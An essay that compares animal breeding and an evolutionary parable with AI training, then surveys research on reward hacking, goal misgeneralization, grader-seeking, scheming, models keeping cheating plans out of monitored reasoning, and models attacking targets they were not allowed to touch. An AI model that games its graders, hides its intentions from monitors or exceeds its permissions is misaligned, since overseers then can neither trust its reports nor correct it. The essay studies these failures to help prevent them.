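Breeding for eggs is harder, because the number a hen lays depends partly on the hens around her. Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. Suppose that nine hens share a cage, and that one bully lays 20 more eggs a year than she otherwise would because she drives the others from the food. Her bullying costs each of the other eight 5 eggs (the numbers are invented). A breeder who picks the best individual layers sees a gain of 20 eggs and breeds from her. A breeder who scores the whole cage sees

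20 − (8 × 5) = −20

and doesn't.

In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed hens with the same father together, scored each cage as a whole, and kept or rejected each family as a group. Between the second generation and the sixth, the share of hens dying in a year fell from 68% to 8.8%, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Average survival roughly doubled, from 169 days to 348, while the rate at which living hens laid rose by less than a third.

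Muir's experiment compared hens selected by the cage with an unselected line whose hens lived alone, about 9.1% of which died in a year. It shows that hens selected by the cage can live together about as safely as other hens live apart. It doesn't show how badly a line selected bird by bird would have done, although people sometimes describe it as a contest between the two methods. Without unselected hens in shared cages, it is also hard to rule out that better care explains part of the improvement. But mortality fell from 68% to 8.8% in four generations, which is probably too large a drop for better care to explain all of it.

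Muir bred peaceful hens by changing what he scored, without having to identify the bullies or know why they pecked. When AI agents work together, developers face a similar choice between rewarding each agent for its own part and rewarding all of them for the joint result.

### Chickens that breeders have to keep hungry

Breeders of meat chickens, or broilers, selected for fast growth, and the birds' growth rate rose by more than 400% between 1957 and 2005, according to figures cited in *Evolution of maternal feed restriction practices over 60 years of selection* (Carney, Anthony and colleagues, 2022). Fast growth takes a lot of food, so the breeders were also selecting for appetite.

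Broilers live for six to eight weeks, but their parents, which carry the same genes, have to stay healthy for 60 to 70 weeks, as *The effect of feed and water provision strategies* points out. Parents that eat as much as they like tend to become lame, suffer heart failure and lose fertility, according to *Food restriction reduces neurogenesis in the avian hippocampal formation*. Farmers therefore ration the parents' feed.

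To see how this had changed, Carney and colleagues raised hens from four strains that researchers had kept without further selection since 1957, 1978, 1995 and 2015. They let some hens eat freely and limited the feed of others to keep them at the weight breeding companies now recommend.

| Strain | Ration, as a share of what freely fed hens ate | Weight at 22 weeks, as a share of freely fed hens' |
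|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 99.4% | 100% |
| 1978 | 57% | 61% |
| 1995 | 29.5% | 46% |
| 2015 | 24.9% | 38% |

The 1957 hens hardly needed rationing, whereas the 2015 hens got a quarter of what they would have eaten. Van Emous, Kemp and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of different feeding strategies on behavior and performance*, object that this exaggerates the restriction, because freely fed modern hens are far heavier and so eat more. They prefer to compare birds of the same weight, which puts the cut in energy at 47%. Some of them work for the breeding company Aviagen, but the objection is sound. Hens still go hungry on a 47% cut, and rationed hens peck compulsively at empty feeders. The team reduced this pecking by bulking out the feed with straw and serving it twice a day.

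The breeders got the growth they selected for, but the chickens want to eat, not to be heavy. That drive becomes harmful in birds that live ten times as long as the ones breeders judge by their growth. This is the same kind of proxy problem as the human taste for sugar, and it arose even though the breeders knew exactly what they were selecting for.

They also know how to fix it. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* notes that slower-growing lines need less rationing or none. The European Food Safety Authority's *Welfare of broilers on farm* considers adding appetite suppressants to the feed, which would reduce hens' appetite roughly as semaglutide reduces people's. Presumably companies keep the fast-growing lines because the extra meat is worth more to them than the trouble of rationing the parents. Similarly, if users give high ratings to a chatbot that agrees with their delusions,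 an AI company may understand the problem and still be slow to change the ratings.

### A designer who goes away

Foxes and chickens can't do much to change the world they live in. To add that ability, Byrnes retells human history in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* with a designer, Ev, in place of natural selection. Ev is a clever but not all-knowing demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to do about as well as possible in inclusive genetic fitness, given how everyone else behaves. She gives them brains that learn, then adds drives: pain to keep them from injury, a taste for sweet food to get them to eat when they are hungry, and curiosity to make them explore. She tests the design on groups of people in ancient Africa, adjusts it until it works, then leaves and returns in 2025.

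The imagined selector finds that people still like sex and sweet food, but they take semaglutide because they dislike the hunger she gave them, and hormones because they dislike the fertility. They satisfy their urge to explore by wandering through video games indoors. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Byrnes sees a general drift towards reward hacking, which in machine learning means scoring well on the training signal in ways the designers did not intend. He adds that individuals often refuse to go along with this drift. He does not want to take cocaine, for example. He also notes that people's deepest attachments are still mostly to other people, though he worries that AI companions may change that.

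Ev had intentions, understood the purpose of every drive and tested her design, so a lack of these can't explain why human behaviour diverged from fitness. In the story, it diverged because she had no way to make people want fitness itself. Her tests couldn't reveal how much this mattered, because in ancient Africa the drives produced roughly the right behaviour without that desire.

Ev has also designed wasps and trees, and she checks on each creation after 5,000 generations, which the story assumes is too short a time for it to evolve further. When one surprises her, the cause is usually external, such as a colder climate or a newly arrived species, though occasionally a burrowing animal has altered its own soil. Humans, however, invented most of what is new in their lives. A designer who expects cold weather can test for it, but it is much harder to test how creatures will respond to options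 they haven't invented yet. Byrnes expects that another 100,000 years would surprise Ev even more.

The story adds no new evidence, since its facts come from human history. It shows only that a thoughtful designer could have ended up with the same result if she had chosen the same drives, which is doubtful in one respect. Selection never gave people an overwhelming desire for descendants, but a designer who thought ahead might have added one as insurance, particularly since Byrnes acknowledges that some contraceptive methods already existed in Ev's test environment. He responds to the complaint that Ev is rather stupid by saying that some AI researchers are no more careful about the drives they propose, and that surprises look predictable in hindsight.

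A selector can also be surprised without being harmed. Byrnes thinks there is no point asking whether Ev would be pleased with modern humans, because she is fictional and the storyteller can give her any aim that fits. She might be delighted or appalled if people replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule. Real developers have actual aims, so a surprise can be clearly good or bad for them.

### If Ev had stayed

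In the story, Ev stays on Mount Olympus for 100,000 years, but Belyaev's team tested every pup monthly and chose new parents in every generation. If Ev had visited once a generation, she would have made 5,000 visits and learned about the pill within a couple of decades after it went on sale. She could then have altered the next generation's drives.

Byrnes grants that this is an important difference. Developers can test a system in a closed environment before release. They can also supervise it while it runs, by spot-checking it and by designing it to accept correction. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, could help with both.

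He puts less trust in the tests. He has watched people all his life and can observe one mind from the inside, yet he is deeply uncertain about what humanity will become. A system that keeps learning may change its values as a person does over decades, and a test covers only a short part of that time. He thinks supervision matters more, provided that people can keep up. When he wrote, people mostly used AI models as tools and judged the results themselves. He expected this to change, because an AI chief executive would have to work things out in new areas by itself. AI agents now do much longer tasks alone, so his worry has become more pressing.

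One of Byrnes's readers was more hopeful because Ev could convey what she wanted only through a few crude drives, whereas developers can train a model on court judgments, works of philosophy and long arguments about how an AI should behave. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, they can also fix whatever they find missing before they build the next one. Byrnes replied that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains. An AI that could learn in this way might change a great deal between releases, and improvements to the next model would come too late for the one already in use.

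### Wanting things that nobody can do yet

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, thinks that alignment will generalise further than capabilities, the reverse of what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. According to Byrnes's summary, Millidge argues that it is usually much easier to find out what people want than to work out how to achieve it. For example, Byrnes does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. People can therefore give an AI preferences about things that neither they nor the AI can do yet, and those preferences will already be in place when the AI learns how. If the AI is unsure what people want, it can ask them or act cautiously.

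A goal that refers to the result itself can cover methods that its designer never imagined. If Ev had made people want descendants above all, she would not have needed to predict the pill, because people would have used any contraceptive in whatever way served that goal. A liking for sex gave them no reason to do so. Developers, unlike Ev, work with systems that can understand a description of the result.

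But the argument depends on the AI being firmly motivated to act on what people want, which is the main point in dispute. Byrnes also asks what happens when a creative system turns from its task to its own drives and looks for new ways to satisfy them. He considers this neither harmless by default nor hopeless. Developers might manage to make a particular concept the system's permanent goal, but Ev never tried this, so we can't learn from the human example whether the goal would last.

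Byrnes has a further objection that applies even if Millidge is right. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses, which he thinks risks a catastrophic leak for very little benefit. An AI that faithfully followed their preferences would help with the research. To talk them out of it, the AI would have to rely on its own judgement, which its developers would need to base on something other than those governments' preferences.

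### Where the three selectors differ

| | Breeder | Ev | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the selector chooses | Parents | Drives | Training data and rewards |
| When the selector checks | Every generation | Once, after 100,000 years | During training and partly during use |
| How far the creatures or systems change their own situation | Hardly at all | Enormously | More as they become more capable |
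| Whether they can understand the selector's aim | No | Only much later | Yes |

Having an intention makes less difference than one might expect, since both Ev and the broiler breeders had one. How soon the selector notices a problem and whether they are willing to act on it matter more. Belyaev checked his foxes far faster than they could change anything. AI developers start with a similar advantage, but they lose it if they let systems work for long periods on things nobody reviews.

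Breeders can also tolerate failures. In the tenth generation, 82% of Belyaev's fox pups were still not tame enough to be classed as elite, but he lost little more than time. A developer can discard bad models just as easily during training, but perhaps not once a very capable one is in use.

The most important difference, shown in the last row of the table, is probably that a fox can't understand what the breeder is trying to achieve, so it can't adopt his aim. It also can't work out which behaviour will get it chosen for breeding and fake that behaviour during the test. An AI system that understands its training might do either.

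## What do trained AI systems do with knowledge of their training?

Belyaev's foxes never knew what he was selecting for, and people understood genetic fitness only after selection had shaped their drives. A large language model, by contrast, trains on text about reinforcement learning before its developers start rewarding it. It can describe what its reward probably depends on, and it can usually describe what its developers want. Pope's argument against the human example depends partly on this difference.

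The difference could help developers a great deal, because they can state their intended goal, explain it and reward a system for acting on it. OpenAI does roughly this with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains models on a large and varied set of examples of how to apply the spec.

A system can understand a goal without having it. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3 wrote code that found the answer the scoring software had already worked out, returned it, and stopped the software from timing the code properly. After o3 had planned a hack like this, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

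An AI system that knows about its training can also try to satisfy the selection process itself, which no early human could do. It might aim for a high score, or for what its developers hope the score measures. Only the first of these has an equivalent in natural selection, which had no developers to hope for anything.

### Different goals with the same score

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research ask which goals training is likely to favour. Their principle is that training strengthens a pattern in a system if that pattern produces behaviour that causes it to be strengthened. When they say an agent wants something, they mean only that it tends to choose actions it expects to bring that thing about.

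They draw the causes and effects as a graph. For a coding agent, the main path runs

actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence in use → long-term results

where "influence in use" is how much a pattern still shapes the system's behaviour once the company has deployed it. To see how strongly training favours a goal, one finds the goal on the graph and asks whether an agent pursuing it would end up with influence.

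Suppose the agent has to write a program that will be checked by ten tests, one of which is faulty because it requires a wrong answer. In this invented scoring, the reward is one point for each test passed plus up to three points from a reward model that scores the agent's final message. An agent that shares the user's goal writes a correct program, passes nine tests and explains that the tenth is faulty. The reward model takes off a point for the admission, so the agent gets 9 + 2 = 11. An agent that adds a special case for the faulty test and reports complete success gets 10 + 3 = 13.

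Agents with very different goals would choose the special case. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something close to it on the graph. A schemer wants something that comes after deployment, such as long-term power, and scores well so that it will be deployed. An agent with a bundle of proxy goals wants things that come before reward, such as passing tests and pleasing whoever reads the message. These agents would behave differently only in new situations.

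| What the agent wants | Score in training | If offered high reward for something harmful | In use, when nobody is scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user intended | 11 | Refuses | Writes correct programs |
| Reward (a fitness-seeker) | 13 | Accepts | Probably acts as if someone might be scoring |
| Long-term power (a schemer) | 13 | Refuses, to avoid exposure | Looks for chances to gain power |
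| Passed tests and pleased readers (a bundle) | 13 | Depends on the bundle | Goes on passing tests, faulty or not |

People who use contraception resemble the bundle, because they want sex, comfort, status and a couple of children rather than fitness itself or something that fitness would bring them. The pleasure-seeker in the worked example is closer to an AI that cares about its own internal signals. Mallen and Shlegeris mention this odd case in a footnote and compare the signals to human happiness.

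Their graph also contains a close parallel to contraception. An agent might want a high number in the log file where the company records rewards. As long as it can raise that number only by passing tests, training strengthens it like any other high scorer. Once it learns to edit the file, it can get the number without the reward, and training no longer favours it. Similarly, sex led to both pleasure and births until contraception let people have the pleasure alone.

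Fixing the faulty test would only partly help, because the agent that wants what the user wants would then score 13, the same as all the others, and training would not favor it.

Mallen and Shlegeris don't predict which kind of motivation developers will get. A general motive such as wanting reward works even in unfamiliar tasks, which counts against long lists of narrow proxies. There are many more ways to be a schemer, because almost any long-term goal can produce one. Bundles of proxies are faster because they don't need to reason about reward. Current models also keep much of what they learned from human writing, and many never try a hack that would have earned reward. One reader praised their model but pointed out that it leaves out reflection, which may strongly shape what powerful systems want. Reflection and culture certainly changed what people want, including how many children they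 want.

### Coins and keys

The maze with red doors was a thought experiment, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a very similar experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Because the target in training was always a yellow line, the agent earned the same reward whether it pursued the colour or the shape.

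The best-known experiment in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs past monsters to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still dodged the monsters skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization, which means that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

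In another game, the agent got its reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. When there were two keys for every chest, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were useless. It kept seeking keys after they stopped being scarce, rather as humans do with sugar.

So critics of the evolution analogy can't say that gradient descent avoids the problem by adjusting the network directly. But the problem was easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became far more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) learned to pursue the coin without any reward information from the new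 levels, though it kept learning in them.

These agents were small networks without language. They knew nothing about coins outside the game or the people who had trained them, so they are comparable to the jewel beetles. The researchers also knew exactly which two goals they needed to separate, which developers of a general system often won't know.

### Cheating with understanding

METR's tests of o3 in 2025 come closer to the human case. On one large set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On a set of AI research tasks it cheated more than 43 times as often, and on one of those tasks it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program, though the tasks may also have been harder.

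METR then added instructions to one of the tasks and did 20 runs with each. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, reproduces the results.

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

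The differences may be due to chance, since there were so few runs. None of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating, although o3 could evidently understand them. METR had also hired people to do the same kinds of task, paying more for higher scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

METR points out that o3 receives no reward for its scores in these tests. It presumably learned to cheat during training, where cheating earned reward, and carried on afterwards. If so, o3 is an adaptation-executor, like a person who enjoys sweets in a rich country. But it might instead have been trying to satisfy whoever was scoring it, and we can't tell which from its behaviour in these tests.

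### Users or graders?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and at OpenAI. Their idea is that if a model cares what the grader rewards, then changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour. (The grader is the automated process that scores a model in training.)

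They couldn't simply tell the model what the grader liked, because models often recognise such statements as a test. Instead they trained it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preferences as fact. There was another difficulty. A model that reads that graders like a certain style of code may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to be helpful. So the documents always set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred one style and OpenAI's leadership the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

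gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the grader prefers the opposite)

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and a model that follows the leadership has a negative one.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership instead, its behaviour changed comparatively little. Training had apparently made it more sensitive to graders in particular rather than to authorities in general. The trend was clear on some kinds of coding task and weaker on others.

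A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
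| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest when it believed honesty scored well, even though its documents also said the leadership preferred finished tasks. A developer who saw only the 9% might have thought the model had learned to keep its word.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. Learning to cheat therefore doesn't always make a model favour the grader strongly.

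Unlike most people, late o3 behaved partly as a fitness-seeker. This fits Pope's explanation of why people don't aim at fitness, because o3 had the concept it needed and early humans didn't. But it isn't good news for developers, because o3 put the grader's preferences ahead of theirs. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from a schemer that wants it as a means to something else.

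### Ability, difficulty and training

More capable models cheat more skilfully. Rogero's early examples include a simulated boat that went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing its race. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then tried to find the answer key online and decode it. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. Rogero says OpenAI's models had exploited one of the company's internal systems for over two months before that, and that the company noticed only when the system crashed.

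Cheating on this scale makes a model's ability hard to measure. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR does not trust either figure.

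It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more often. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' performance on visible and hidden tests, and finds that the gap is smaller for stronger models but never zero. Part of that gap is probably due to incompetence, because weak models write fragile programs that fail hidden tests without any cheating. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models mostly cheated more, with exceptions among GPT models in one study and Claude models in the other. Because the exceptions in each study came from a single company, training is a likely cause.

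Task difficulty also affects how often models cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every leading coding model tried to hack its tasks, rarely on easy problems and more widely on hard ones. Some did so after recognising that they were being tested. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), 13 models did tasks that offered both an honest route and a shortcut, and models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A more capable model finds fewer tasks hard, so it may cheat less on any fixed set of tasks, but its users will then give it harder ones.

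Comparing models that share an origin helps separate the effects of training from those of ability. Thaman compared two models that DeepSeek built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mostly from examples, cheated 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement, cheated 13.9% of the time. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested four such pairs in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In each pair, the model with more reinforcement learning exploited flaws in its instructions more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% outside coding and 301% in coding, where much of the training had taken place.

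Reinforcement learning also makes models more capable, so these comparisons don't isolate its effect on motives. Some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough into a task to cheat. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how long a model could reason before acting, which increases capability without further training. All six models tested this way cheated more with long reasoning than with short reasoning, but the effect was weak, and for three of them it was within the margin of error. So greater capability probably doesn't fully explain the effect of training.

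Models can also learn to cheat while in use. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games, and the solution was hidden where they could find it. They often played several games before finding the solution. Once a model had cheated, it was much more likely to cheat again.

### Permission to cheat

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. According to Rogero, a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

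Anthropic had more success by telling the model during training that hacking was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. The model could still hack, but its other bad behaviour was much less of a problem. The coding example suggests why. If the user says "make all ten tests pass, even the faulty one", an agent that wants what the user wants will also add the special case and score 13, so training no longer penalises it for following instructions. Rogero says nobody understands well why the method works, and later research found gaps in it. The instructions telling o3 not to cheat, by contrast, came after training had shaped its habits.

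Developers can instead try to catch cheating and punish it. They can have a second model read the first one's written reasoning, which often includes an explicit plan to cheat. But when developers build such a monitor into the reward, a model can learn to keep the plan out of its reasoning and cheat anyway. METR would prefer that they use the monitor to find loopholes and then close them. Thaman tested a version of this, using measures such as removing access to files that contained answers. Cheating fell by 87.7%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. These measures remove opportunities to cheat but presumably don't change any wish to do so.

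### Researchers that cheat a little

AI systems can now correct other AI systems in hours. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one failure to reduce in a small open model. The ten failures included deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

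Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

and the overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on the third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. So an agent couldn't do well by fixing only the easy cases. This mattered, because methods developed against a single benchmark didn't carry over to others.

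With several benchmarks, the improvements did carry over. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to beat it. The comparison favored the agents, because they could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

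Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and in others it tried to disguise a plan that the rules forbade. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. The researchers add that the agents weren't trying hard to escape detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring itself.

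In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a set of alignment tests, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is encouraging for anyone who doubts that developers can keep up with more capable systems. But the agents need a way to measure the problem they are trying to fix, and nobody has one for a failure that hasn't appeared yet. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extended reinforcement learning on other tasks.

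### A model that cheats less

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, less than three months after METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is more capable than Sol and appears to cheat much less. In one test, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding equipment, which the models had no permission to attack. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

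OpenAI says it changed everything from the data to the grading. It penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, but did not train Astra on planted targets of this kind. It built some of its other tests only after training had ended. In one of them, Sol tried to get round a warning in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also had both models redo 54,218 tasks from its own staff, and monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra.

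So more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. But Astra might have learned what testers look for. In its written reasoning on the staff tasks, it showed awareness that it might be being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. It also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible faults could mean that models had learned to hide them.

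Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol, but considered this weak evidence because Astra so often suspected it was being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security exercises in which it could apparently reach the internet. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. Astra seems to respond to a plain prohibition much better than o3 did, though the two models' tasks were very different.

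Some of the improvement is probably real. When OpenAI left out the staff tasks in which either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues' method could provide better evidence, because it works even if the model notices the test. If Astra still behaved well after learning from invented documents that the grader rewards cheating, it would be much easier to believe that Astra had adopted its developers' goal.
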